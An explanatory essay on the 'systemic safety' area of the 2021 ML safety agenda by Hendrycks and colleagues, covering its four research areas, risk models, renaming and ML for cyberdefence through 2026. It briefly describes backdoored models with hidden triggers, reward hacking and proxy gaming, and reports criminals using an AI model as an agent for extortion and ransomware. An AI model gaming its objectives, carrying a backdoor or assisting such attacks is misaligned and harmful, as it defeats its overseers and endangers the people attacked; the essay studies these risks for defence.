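# Systemic Safety in the 2021 Machine-Learning Safety Agenda

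## What was the 2021 agenda, and what were its four problem areas?

Systemic safety is one of four research areas that Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, an agenda for reducing the dangers of machine learning (ML). In ML, a program called a model acquires its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The other three areas, robustness, monitoring and alignment, mostly concern the model. Systemic safety means using ML to reduce risks in how people and institutions handle ML systems, such as cyberattacks and poor decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues at first called it "external safety".

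In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt were at the University of California, Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini was at Google and John Schulman was at OpenAI. They expected most readers to be technical ML researchers, so they kept to problems that could be studied with experiments. For each problem they gave a motivation and then a list of research directions. They left out a full discussion of existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's long-term future. Hendrycks explained in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), a forum post he co-wrote, that much of an academic audience would not have been receptive to one. The 2021 paper instead uses plane crashes, a stock-market crash and the close calls of the Cold War as examples.

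Hendrycks and colleagues defined ML safety as ML research that aims to make the adoption of ML more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term risks and on "long-tail" risks, which are rare events with severe consequences. They gave priority to problems that more capable models would make worse, or that looked likely to grow harder during the 2020s. They described their four problems as "ready for research", meaning that researchers could start or continue work on them in the next few years. This label implies little about how near a solution is, and it fits some of the proposals better than others. Researchers already had benchmarks for attacks on image classifiers, but Hendrycks and colleagues called their own approach to institutional decisions speculative.

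"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" bases its case for starting early partly on engineering history. It cites a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that engineers make about 75 per cent of the most critical safety decisions early in a system's development. The Internet's designers did not have safety or security in mind, and decades of patches have not made up for it. The paper argues that methods for ordinary software will not carry over to ML, because nobody writes a model's control flow by hand and nobody can repair it with a few lines of code. It also warns against relying on markets and regulators alone to ensure safety. Boeing took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep pace with its competitors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people.

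### Robustness, monitoring and alignment

Robustness research tries to build models that withstand adversaries, unusual situations and rare extreme events. For example, a driverless car has to recognise a stop sign that is tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel, and ignore one that is printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Each case is rare, but there are many of them and a single error can kill. Petabytes of driving data had not solved the problem, so *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* called for tests with harsher and stranger conditions. It also argued that the field had concentrated too much on attackers who may alter an image only very slightly. Real attackers face no such limit. Malware, for instance, doesn't have to resemble any harmless program as long as the detector misses it.

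Monitoring involves detecting malicious use, anomalies and unexpected abilities in models. One problem is backdoors. An attacker who can tamper with a model's training data or parameters can train it to behave normally except when a chosen trigger appears. In the paper's example, a building's face-recognition system admits an attacker who wears a particular item of jewellery. A tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find it by chance. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* proposes an ongoing contest between researchers who plant backdoors and researchers who try to find them. Monitoring also includes calibration (forecasts made with 70 per cent confidence should come true 70 per cent of the time) and screening new models for abilities that nobody had noticed.

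Alignment is the work of building models that represent hard-to-specify human values and pursue them safely. Designers usually have to substitute a measurable proxy for what they want. In a boat-racing game, the proxy was the score, and an agent trained by trial and error learned to score highly without finishing the race, while going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. The agenda's remedy for this "proxy gaming" draws on its other problem areas. An agent that maximises a learned measure of success will seek out errors in that measure much as an attacker would, so the measure has to be robust, and monitors should detect when the agent exploits those errors.

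### What the authors kept from 2016, and what they added

Schulman and Steinhardt had also contributed to an earlier list of this kind, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). It covered accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from the poor design of AI systems, and illustrated five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way (negative side effects), or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It might need more human guidance than anyone has time to give, for instance on whether a stray object belongs to somebody (scalable oversight). It might put a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying out strategies (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

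Hendrycks and colleagues described their list as revised and expanded with five years of hindsight, and said that robustness and parts of alignment extended the earlier themes. Reward hacking reappears as proxy gaming, side effects as unintended consequences, and distributional shift as part of robustness. Scalable oversight and safe exploration lose their separate headings. The additions they named include emergent capabilities, which are abilities that appear in large models although nobody trained for them. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, had picked up arithmetic this way as it grew. They also named the risks surrounding the deployment of ML, which systemic safety addresses.

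The two papers also differ in how they treat deliberate harm, though the later paper does not dwell on this. Amodei and colleagues focused on accidents, which no one intends. They said they strongly supported work on security, policy and other fields, but set those fields aside. The 2021 agenda repeatedly considers people who mean harm, including those who craft deceptive inputs, poison training data, use models for malicious ends or break into the software around them. Only the break-ins belong squarely to systemic safety, so the step beyond accidents did not depend on the new category. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes a similar comparison and credits the later agenda with a wider scope that includes monitoring and systemic effects.

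### The Swiss cheese figure

The 2021 agenda uses a drawing of Swiss cheese slices to show how its areas fit together. The image comes from the study of accidents, and Dung and Mai trace it to work by James Reason in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). Each slice is a protection with holes in it, and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up. In the 2021 version, the slices represent avenues of safety research.

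The accompanying argument begins with alignment. A model with bad objectives may be unsafe by itself. Even if researchers could give a model good objectives, a Black Swan event might still lead it to pursue the wrong goal, an attacker might fool it or take over the software it runs on, and people would still have to watch for malicious use and unexpected abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore concluded that safety requires research on all four problems. This conclusion does not settle how much work each should get. Compromised software is the only danger in this passage that falls under systemic safety; the passage does not mention bad decisions by institutions.

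Dung and Mai calculate how much protection extra layers of safeguards provide. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the ten safeguards protect no better than one, and the chance of disaster stays at one in ten. By the same reasoning, four independent safeguards with the same failure rate would all fail together once in ten thousand times.

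The four areas are probably not fully independent. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* stressed that its problems are interconnected. Anomaly detection, for example, helps to expose proxy gaming, spot suspicious network activity and trigger fail-safes. The paper presented this overlap as a reason to work on all the problems, but it also means that several layers of protection could fail at once. The paper reported that detectors for large-scale images could not yet reliably flag random noise as anomalous. Money is another common cause of failure. Dung and Mai's list of shared weaknesses begins with a low willingness or ability to pay the "safety tax", the loss of performance or other expense involved in making a system safe. A company in a race might economise on every layer together, as Boeing did when it cut corners on design and put pressure on inspectors.

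*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes a broader objection, that the Swiss cheese model treats failure as random when risk depends on how a system is built. It argues that designers would do better to remove hazards than to stack defences against them. Hendrycks had already moved some way in this direction. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warned against accident models that assume a single chain of cause and effect, and described safety as a property of a whole system of people and machines, but they kept layered defence as one principle of safe design. The 2021 paper called its figure "highly simplified", and the figure is more useful as a reason for breadth than as a way to estimate risk.

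Later versions of the diagram have more concrete slices. Those in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) include safety culture, information security and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) applies the diagram to the safeguards developers place around their models. This is closer to the original meaning, because a filter can stop a harmful output directly, while research can help only once someone applies its results. Attackers still get past such safeguards at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

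### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Hendrycks and Mazeika also gave the four areas a common vocabulary, which they took from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger, and its size depends on how severe and how common it is. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with the hazard, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them when they do. The owners of a chemical plant can lower the risk of a leak by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building far from towns (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability). In this scheme, alignment reduces the hazards that models pose, monitoring reduces exposure, robustness reduces vulnerability, and systemic safety reduces all three.

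The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which Hendrycks directs, taught students the same breakdown. According to *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, the course included a lecture on it near the start, before the sections on the four areas.

An invented example shows how the factors multiply. Suppose a company lets an ML agent order payments, and the agent orders 100 improper payments of £10,000 each a year, a hazard of £1,000,000. A monitor on the agent's behaviour stops 80 per cent of these orders, leaving an exposure of 0.2. A second model screens the rest and wrongly approves half of them, a vulnerability of 0.5. The expected loss is £1,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.5, or £100,000 a year. The loss would fall to £50,000 if better alignment halved the number of improper orders, if the monitor let through half as many, or if the screening model made half as many mistakes. With all three improvements,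 it would fall to £12,500. Systemic safety might reduce every factor a little. If tighter network security and better-informed managers cut each by a tenth, the loss would fall from £100,000 to £72,900.

The arithmetic simplifies the theory. Hendrycks and Mazeika called their equation "notional" and said that the multiplication sign merely indicates interaction. The areas also do not all act on the same hazard. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* ties alignment to hazards that come from the model, and robustness to hazards from any other source, so the example needs one model that misbehaves and another that has to withstand the misbehaviour.

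An engineer from the oil and gas industry who took the course raised related doubts in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. The engineer objected that reducing exposure means keeping away from a danger, whereas monitoring mostly uncovers hidden dangers. Thomas Woodside, who had helped to create the course, did not answer this objection, but he suggested a possible reply when responding to another, about whether monitoring can limit the damage from an accident. He wrote that an anomaly detector could recognise a situation in which an AI system would be dangerous and stop its use there, which would reduce exposure. This reply works less well for a scan that finds a backdoor before release, since the developers would then presumably remove the hazard itself. The engineer would have preferred a simpler formula, the probability of an event times the severity of its consequences. Hendrycks's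 later textbook teaches both versions in its section on *Risk Decomposition*.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a longer equation, which divides the product by the ability to cope with an accident or recover from it. If people lost control of a very powerful system, that ability might be zero, and the risk would then have no upper limit.

Systemic safety is the only area without a factor of its own, which troubled the engineer too. To the engineer, it seemed to improve safety in general, for example by strengthening safety culture, without being a barrier against anything. Woodside replied in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* that some of it is a barrier, such as work that prevents attackers from stealing secrets or taking over models. Systemic safety also includes better forecasts for political leaders, which are much harder to describe as a barrier.

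## Why did a technical agenda include risks outside the model?

Hendrycks and colleagues began their section on systemic safety by writing that ML systems "do not exist in a vacuum". They argued that ML systems depend on ordinary software and on the institutions that direct them, and that if the software is insecure or the institutions are in turmoil, even a reliable system with good objectives may fail or serve the wrong ends. They also argued that ML researchers have skills that could make this setting safer, so they should consider using them. The dependence is hard to dispute, but the paper gives too little support for the other two claims.

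### The argument from the setting

A model is a large file of numbers, and other programs have to load it, pass it data and act on its output. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who takes over those programs could control an autonomous ML system without deceiving the model. They also expected that developers would have to keep some models on secure computers because those models would be unsuitable for wide release. Hendrycks and Mazeika added that theft is a greater danger with AI than with earlier weapons, because a thief could spread a powerful system by copying it.

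These examples also support the claim that a bad setting can undermine a good model, at least where the setting is software. For institutions, the evidence is an analogy with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that these weapons were a dependable technology throughout the Cold War, yet misunderstanding and political turbulence led to several close calls. They expected future crises to carry similar risks as armed forces adopt ML. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example of a situation in which leaders have little foresight and must decide very quickly while passions run high.

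The missile analogy shows that reliability is not enough for safety. It is less helpful on alignment, because a missile has no values and goes wherever its operators send it. Whether bad decisions can misdirect an aligned system depends on what the system is aligned with. A system that does whatever its operators want will carry out their mistakes too, but if it follows a broader set of human values, it might resist a few of them, for example by refusing to take part in a reckless attack or at least warning against it.

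Hendrycks and colleagues did not pursue this question, though they came close in their section on alignment. They noted that companies may set the goals of powerful systems, that companies do not pursue only the public interest, and that an economy geared to material wealth is not fully aligned with human values. They treated these institutional faults as background to alignment and proposed no work on them under systemic safety.

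The claim about skills is the weakest of the three. It shows what ML researchers could contribute, but not that ML would help the most in that setting. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link, which reduced the danger of misunderstanding without any improvement in forecasting. Backups, access controls and staff training can similarly protect a computer network without ML. The argument works well as an invitation to ML researchers, which is how Hendrycks and colleagues phrased it, but it would not justify preferring ML tools to other remedies, and they did not claim that it did.

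### The model as object and the model as tool

In systemic safety, researchers use a model as a tool on something else, such as a company's computer network or the information that reaches a head of government. In the other three areas, robustness, monitoring and alignment, they mostly change or inspect the model itself. For example, they harden an image classifier, search a neural network for a backdoor or correct an agent's objective. The one-line definitions that Hendrycks and colleagues gave the areas reflect this difference. The definition of systemic safety begins "Use ML to", while those of robustness and alignment begin with creating or building models, and that of monitoring begins with detecting misuse.

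A footnote in the paper's appendix illustrates the areas with a wet floor. Young adults are less likely than elderly people to be badly hurt in a fall (robustness), and people who heed the warning sign stay off the floor (monitoring). A fan that dries the floor represents systemic safety. The comparison is fair because the fan is a separate machine that improves the surroundings. Hendrycks and Mazeika also divided "a large share" of safety research into AI security, transparency and machine ethics, which roughly correspond to robustness, monitoring and alignment. Systemic safety has no counterpart in that division.

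One objection is that systemic safety applies ML to other problems rather than making ML safe. A malware detector protects a hospital's records whether or not the hospital uses ML. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves wrote of defending "ML and other systems" from automated cyberattacks. Someone could value this work and still classify it as computer security.

The appendix contains some evidence on this point. It sets the agenda's twelve problems against four kinds of risk, in a scheme adapted from the US Department of Defense:

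- risks to the reliable operation of an individual ML system in the near term
- risks to an organisation's ability to operate the system safely
- risks to the ability of society, or of institutions that decisively affect ML, to act prudently
- future risks of all these kinds

In their table of the risks that each research problem directly reduces, Hendrycks and colleagues ticked all four kinds of risk for ML for cybersecurity. For decision-making, they left the box for individual ML systems empty, which implies that better-informed leaders do not directly make any present-day system more reliable. But they left the same box empty for two alignment problems, learning human values and clarifying what those values should be, so an empty box is not enough to exclude a problem from ML safety. The table also suggests why they wanted a fourth area. None of the robustness or monitoring problems has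 a tick for institutional and societal risks, and without systemic safety, only three alignment problems would have had one.

One reply to the objection is that Hendrycks and colleagues defined ML safety by its purpose, which is to make the adoption of ML more beneficial. A tool that prevents the theft of a dangerous model serves that purpose even if it doesn't change the model. Many useful applications of ML could qualify under this definition, but Hendrycks and colleagues set a limit by targeting hazards in the setting that could "decisively" cause ML systems to fail or be misdirected. That includes a stolen model or a hijacked controller, but not ransomware in a hospital without ML. It would include a forecast of a foreign election only if some decision about ML depended on it.

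The agenda also uses models as tools outside the section on systemic safety. Under monitoring, it includes better anomaly detectors for network intrusions, malware and biological threats. Under alignment, it proposes systems that can reason about philosophy at an expert level and help people to correct their objectives. Rejecting systemic safety because it uses models as tools would mean rejecting these proposals as well.

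Hendrycks and Mazeika gave the fullest defence of indirect work. They argued that safety research should not always have to show a direct link to a particular failure, because accidents in complex systems can have many interacting causes. They listed indirect influences including safety culture, the cost of safety features, the resources of safety teams, competitive pressure and "leadership epistemics", meaning how aware, prudent or wise leaders are. This gives leaders' judgement a recognised place in accident theory, whereas the 2021 paper had supported its importance mainly with the Cold War analogy.

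Almost anything can affect safety indirectly. The argument removes a reason for excluding systemic safety, but it does not show how much good the work would do. Hendrycks and Mazeika's case for cyberdefence relies on a long chain of events. Large automated attacks, for instance on power grids, could cause political turbulence and conflict between great powers, which would push states to develop devastating new weapons, some of which might use AI. Each link is believable, but the chance that all of them hold is smaller than the chance of any one. In the questionnaire at the end of their paper, researchers list direct and diffuse effects separately and describe a future scenario in which their work could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. The answers make such a chain easier to criticise, but they do not measure its probability.

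The objection is therefore stronger against some parts of the category than others. Securing the computers that hold or run a powerful model is ML safety on almost any definition. General cyberdefence and political forecasting count only if one defines ML safety by its purpose and accepts a fairly long causal chain.

### Techno-solutionism and the place of policy

A related worry is techno-solutionism, the habit of treating social or political problems as if technology could solve them. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly conceded that this approach "has limitations", but encouraged technical researchers to use their skills on hazards in the deployment environment. They also stated that policy and governance work would be integral to safe deployment, citing Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda on AI governance among other works.

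This division of labour is reasonable, but the concession would have been more useful if the paper had explained when an ML tool is the wrong remedy, particularly as it proposes ML for a largely political problem. For example, a more accurate forecast may change nothing if leaders ignore good advice because it is inconvenient.

The gap between a broad theory of why accidents happen and a much narrower set of remedies is easier to see in the 2022 paper. Hendrycks and Mazeika quoted the engineer Nancy Leveson's view that safety culture is the most important thing to fix to prevent future accidents. Managers and regulators have more control than ML researchers over most of the influences they listed. Yet the research directions they placed under systemic safety are all technical, and they left policy work out of scope.

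System safety is an older engineering discipline that is easily confused with systemic safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) quotes Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, who defines it as the management of hazards through analysis, design and management procedures. This definition doesn't give priority to ML tools, or to tools of any kind. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dobbe drew seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work and offered methods for governance as well as design. He concluded that managing AI safety requires several disciplines and a shared language that lets all levels of society take part.

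*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* responds to the International AI Safety Report rather than the 2021 agenda, but its complaint applies fairly strongly to systemic safety, where the problems are partly social and the proposed methods are technical. It applies less to one idea that Hendrycks and colleagues mentioned only in passing. They suggested that ML tools for auditing the industry could become part of the category if they made regulation more effective. Such tools would support policy directly, and their value would depend on regulators having the power to act on the findings.

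### Accident, misuse and structural risk

Two years before the agenda, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out structural risk. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way that nobody intended. In misuse, somebody uses the system for a malicious purpose, as *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* also explains. Structural risk comes from the way a technology changes people's surroundings and incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked, for instance, whether a technology creates new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between a system's safety and its performance, and whether it makes competition look more like a winner-take-all contest.

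"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" gives nuclear deterrence as one example of a field that AI might destabilise. Suppose AI helps one country locate another's hidden missiles. The second country may fear losing them in a surprise attack and put its forces on higher alert. War has become more likely, even though the AI worked correctly and nobody has used it maliciously yet.

Like structural risk, systemic safety covers more than faulty systems and malicious users. But structural risk is a kind of cause, and its remedies might include treaties, regulation or changes in how companies compete. Systemic safety means using ML tools as the remedy for more than one kind of cause, including cyberattacks, which are ordinary misuse, and rash decisions under the pressure of an arms race, which are closer to structural risk.

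The agenda's clearest example of a structural risk is Boeing's rush to keep up with its competitors. The introduction uses it as a reason not to rely on markets and regulators alone, but the section on systemic safety proposes nothing to reduce competitive pressure. The example also shows that more than one of the three labels can apply to a single event, since Boeing's crashes were accidents with a commercial cause. Hendrycks and colleagues did not cite the 2019 article, although they cited other work by both of its authors. The resemblance is not evidence that they took the category from it.

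### From external to systemic safety

The third version of the agenda, from December 2021, calls the area "External Safety". By June 2022 Hendrycks and colleagues had renamed it "Systemic Safety" and added the word "broader" to describe the risks in its definition. One text of the paper uses both names, with "External Safety" in its headings and "Systemic Safety" in its appendix tables. Its passage on the Cold War also already refers to "systemic safety issues".

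There is no known explanation for the change from "external" to "systemic". The best clue is that Hendrycks and Mazeika distinguished inherent hazards from systemic ones. Inherent hazards come from the system itself, like the dangerous materials in a chemical plant, while systemic hazards come from the broader combination of people and technology, including management and safety culture. "External" implies that managers and institutions lie outside the system, whereas Leveson's approach counts them as parts of it. "Systemic" fits that approach better, which may be why the name changed, but this is an inference.

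The scope also changed. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues gave cybersecurity and decision-making as two examples and said that ML to help people cooperate might become another topic. Hendrycks and Mazeika later added "cooperative AI", which aims to reduce failures of cooperation among AI systems and between AI systems and people. They imagined reputation systems for artificial agents, and agents that help strangers and return favours. Researchers would be trying to improve such agents themselves, so part of cooperative AI would fit just as well under alignment. The addition weakened the contrast between changing a model and using one as a tool. The suggested tools for auditors did not get their own heading.

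The standard definition of systemic safety then came to include cooperation. *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, by Hendrycks, Krakovna and colleagues, described the area for a meeting at the ML conference NeurIPS in December 2022. It listed cyberattacks, cooperation and the decisions of public servants. The 2021 paper had mentioned political leaders and military command centres, so the new wording covered more people and sounded less military.

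In March 2024 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) announced SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks. CAIS's *$250K in Prizes* kept the names of the other three areas but called the fourth "Safety Applications". Its definition was almost the same as the workshop's but left out the examples. CAIS gave no reason for this change either. The new label is the plainest of the three because it describes the work as applied ML, but a newcomer could not tell from it which applications qualify.

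A section of Hendrycks's textbook returns to the older name, *Systemic Safety*, and extends the subject to engineered pandemics and disinformation. Hendrycks and Mazeika had already proposed using anomaly detectors to scan hospitals for new biological threats, but they had listed this work under monitoring.

The textbook also uses a different test for what belongs in the category. In 2021 the main concern was that a dangerous setting could make ML systems fail or go astray. The textbook covers dangers in the world that progress in AI may make worse, and AI research that could reduce them. An engineered pandemic fits this test better than the 2021 one, because it would not normally cause a model to malfunction. The 2021 paper had already moved in this direction by warning that ML could make cyberattacks cheaper and more powerful. The broader test brings the category closer to a programme for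 defending society against the effects of AI. This makes the objection about applied ML harder to answer, because what the research protects no longer has to involve an ML system.

### Other meanings of "systemic"

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, uses "systemic AI safety" to mean research on protecting the social systems and infrastructure in which people deploy AI, and has funded such research through grants. This overlaps a good deal with the textbook's systemic safety, but it also covers remedies that are not ML tools. For example, a study of how hospitals or banks should change their procedures could count.

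"Systemic risk" in the European Union's AI Act is a legal term for certain dangers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The risk must be specific to the models' high-impact capabilities. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That effect must be able to spread widely along the chain of businesses that use the models. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

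Developers of models with systemic risk have to test the models (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and intrusion. In the 2021 agenda, the testing would mostly fall under robustness and monitoring. Only protection from theft and intrusion comes close to systemic safety, the agenda's fourth area, and developers may provide it without using ML. A search for papers on "systemic" AI risk will therefore find many unrelated to the fourth area, and miss work on intrusion detection or forecasting that doesn't use the word.

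## What did the agenda ask of machine learning for cyberdefense, and how has that fared?

Hendrycks and colleagues gave two reasons for applying ML to cyberdefence. Attackers could hijack ML systems or steal models through flaws in ordinary software, and ML might make cyberattacks in general cheaper and more common. Hacking took specialised skills in 2021, but they warned that it could require much less skill if someone adapted a leading model to the task. Attacks might then become faster, stealthier and more likely to succeed.

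The worry about low-effort attacks is partly economic. Defenders can seldom make a break-in impossible, so they try to make it cost more than it is worth. This strategy may stop working if ML gives attackers many more low-effort options. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that attackers could then gain the advantage, as they already had against ML models, but called the severity of the risk speculative. In the 2022 post *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, Hendrycks added that a superintelligent system could influence the world faster through cyberattacks than through physical action.

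### The proposed defences

The paper proposed tools for six tasks. It specified measures of success only for attack prediction, so the other measures in this table are ones researchers commonly use.

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection | Log-ins and network traffic | An alarm about a possible intruder or impersonator | Recall and false-positive rate |
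| Malware detection | A program file, possibly in disguise | The probability that the file is malicious | Recall at a very low false-positive rate |
| Modelling software behaviour | A record of what a program normally does | An alarm when the program departs from it, for example by sending data when it should not | Recall and false-positive rate |
| Attack prediction | Signs of an attack in progress | A warning about the attack's next phase | Lead time, precision, recall and quality of explanation |
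| Finding flaws | A program's code | The place and nature of a suspected flaw | Number of confirmed flaws and of false reports |
| Patching | Code with a known flaw | Corrected code | Whether the flaw has gone and the program still works |

Recall is the share of real attacks that a tool catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that set off an alarm. Lead time is how far in advance a warning comes. Suppose a system warns that an intruder who has taken over one employee's account will probably try to reach the payroll server next. An hour's notice is much more useful than a minute's, and a good explanation of the warning helps the security team decide whether to shut down the account.

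To detect malware, Hendrycks and colleagues suggested training models on very large collections of unlabelled program files. A model that has learned what software usually looks like may recognise malicious code even when its author has disguised it.

A patched program may pass all its tests and still contain a variant of the original flaw, because tests cover only what somebody thought to check. Under the process that OpenAI proposed in October 2026 for serious flaws, testers therefore use advanced models to search for ways around each new patch, according to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026).

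### Why most alarms can be false

In its section on monitoring, the paper called for detectors with high recall and few false alarms, because operators who receive too many false alarms stop paying attention. This is hard to achieve when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's network records 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector with 90 per cent recall catches 9 of them. If it also flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless events, it raises about 1,000 false alarms:

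Precision = 9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9 per cent

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check each one, a day's alarms will take about 168 hours, which is a full shift for 21 people. Even catching all ten attacks would raise the share of alarms that are real only to about 1 per cent. But if the false-positive rate fell to 0.001 per cent, there would be about 10 false alarms a day and nearly half of all alarms would be real. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because this detector classifies about 99.9 per cent of events correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would classify about 99.999 per cent correctly.

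It can also be unclear which events are malicious. In October 2026, two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, became public in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. Fastly, a company that carries and filters web traffic, stored about 250,000 requests from tools with that name in roughly a day and a half. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* reports that about a third of this traffic was labelled as defensive, for example as an authorised check, but an attacker could use the same label. The attacks also had no fixed text for a filter to match, so defenders had to rely on less certain signs.

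### The "clearly defensive" rule

Hendrycks and colleagues thought offensive and defensive security might become harder to separate, and they recommended techniques that are "clearly defensive". As an example, Hendrycks later said that researchers should work on detectors rather than automated pentesters, which are programs that attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

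An intrusion detector meets this standard fairly easily, but a tool that finds flaws doesn't, because a description of an unrepaired flaw is as useful to an attacker as to a developer. Even a patch shows where the flaw was. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026) quotes the security researcher Himanshu Anand, who said that AI can turn a patch into a working attack in 30 minutes.

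The paper nevertheless included both finding and patching flaws among its directions. One way to reconcile them with the rule is to restrict who may use a tool rather than which techniques researchers may study. OpenAI has done this with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model it offers only to verified defenders (Help Net Security, *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them*, 2026). Such limits work only while attackers cannot get a similar model elsewhere.

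The third version of the paper, from December 2021, suggested that ML could help with fuzzing, which means generating unexpected inputs to a program to find flaws that make it crash. The June 2022 version drops this suggestion but keeps the broader goal of finding flaws. Hendrycks and colleagues gave no reason for the change. Fuzzing has clear defensive uses. According to the National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025), developers use it widely to test software because it brings immediate benefits without wasting their time on false positives.

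### Objections from 2022

Hendrycks rated ML for cyberdefence two out of three for importance and three out of three for neglectedness and tractability. It seemed tractable because it applies ML and may not need new fundamental research. The lower score for importance reflects the possibility that reckless groups who cannot steal a powerful system will build one. The post also listed four criticisms, without endorsing them all.

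One recommendation was that funders should explore the area before making large commitments. This was sensible in 2022, when there were few results to judge. Companies have since gone well beyond exploration. By October 2026, OpenAI had committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools, mainly for organisations with few resources, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*.

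Another criticism was that the area would do good only if funders strongly discouraged work that makes attacks more powerful. This is a fair condition, and the "clearly defensive" rule is meant to meet it. But funders of safety research had limited influence over how powerful attacks became, because much of the new ability to attack came from general progress in models that write and analyse code. Hendrycks had expected the same progress to improve defences.

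A third group of critics dismissed the area as realpolitik. They argued that a system will be about as safe or unsafe no matter who holds it, so keeping it out of the wrong hands achieves little. Hendrycks answered this in his case for the area by pointing out that attackers could take an aligned system and make it misaligned. Theft also removes a safeguard even if the thief changes nothing, because the developer can switch off its own copy of a dangerous model but not the stolen one.

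The remaining objection is that a long chain of events separates cyberattacks from a great-power war and then from existential catastrophe. Critics argued that if even a nuclear war would probably not end humanity, it may be worth securing particular models but not computers in general. In practice, the two are hard to separate. The National Academies warn that a tiny flaw in a seemingly unimportant component can compromise the whole of a poorly designed system. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) reports that some attackers used the PHP flaws to break into firewalls, which are meant to keep intruders out, and then moved into the network behind one of them. The objection does support securing the computers that hold models first, but a laboratory that secured only those could be exposed in the same way.

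### Cheaper attacks

The prediction that ML would lower the barrier to hacking has held. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its Claude model as an autonomous agent for theft and extortion, including to help choose which data to steal and how much ransom to demand. Another criminal, with little technical skill, used Claude to build ransomware and sold it as a service. Anthropic concluded that AI agents were making complex cybercrime easier, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

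In May 2026 Google reported the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to build an attack on a previously unknown flaw. A well-known cybercrime group had planned to use it on a large scale, but Google warned the software's supplier and disrupted the attack before it began, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak the Same Day Google Confirmed the First AI-Built Zero-Day* (2026).

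Hendrycks and colleagues imagined someone fine-tuning a model (training it further) for hacking. A general-purpose product was good enough for the criminals in Anthropic's report, without that extra training. These cases show that AI has made some attacks easier. They are weaker evidence that attacks have become more common, since companies can report only the misuse they notice.

There is less evidence of the danger to ML systems themselves. The confirmed PHP break-ins were mostly at firewalls, and the criminals in Anthropic's report were after data and money. One incident comes closer to an attack on ML systems. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts ML models for other people. Because AI attacked infrastructure that AI developers share, the incident combines both dangers the paper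 describes.

### AI that finds and fixes flaws

In 2021 language models were only beginning to write useful code. Hendrycks and colleagues correctly took this as a sign that future systems could repair software flaws as well as flag them. By June 2025 OpenAI's systems had found previously unknown flaws in other organisations' software, as the company announced in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025). Automatic repair was also a goal of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

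In March 2026, OpenAI released a preview of Codex Security, a tool that finds security flaws and proposes patches. By late June, it had scanned more than 30 million code changes in 30,000 codebases, and OpenAI counted more than 500,000 findings as fixed, according to Help Net Security. The number of fixes is hard to interpret because it relies on automated checks of whether each problem was gone and combines minor weaknesses with dangerous ones.

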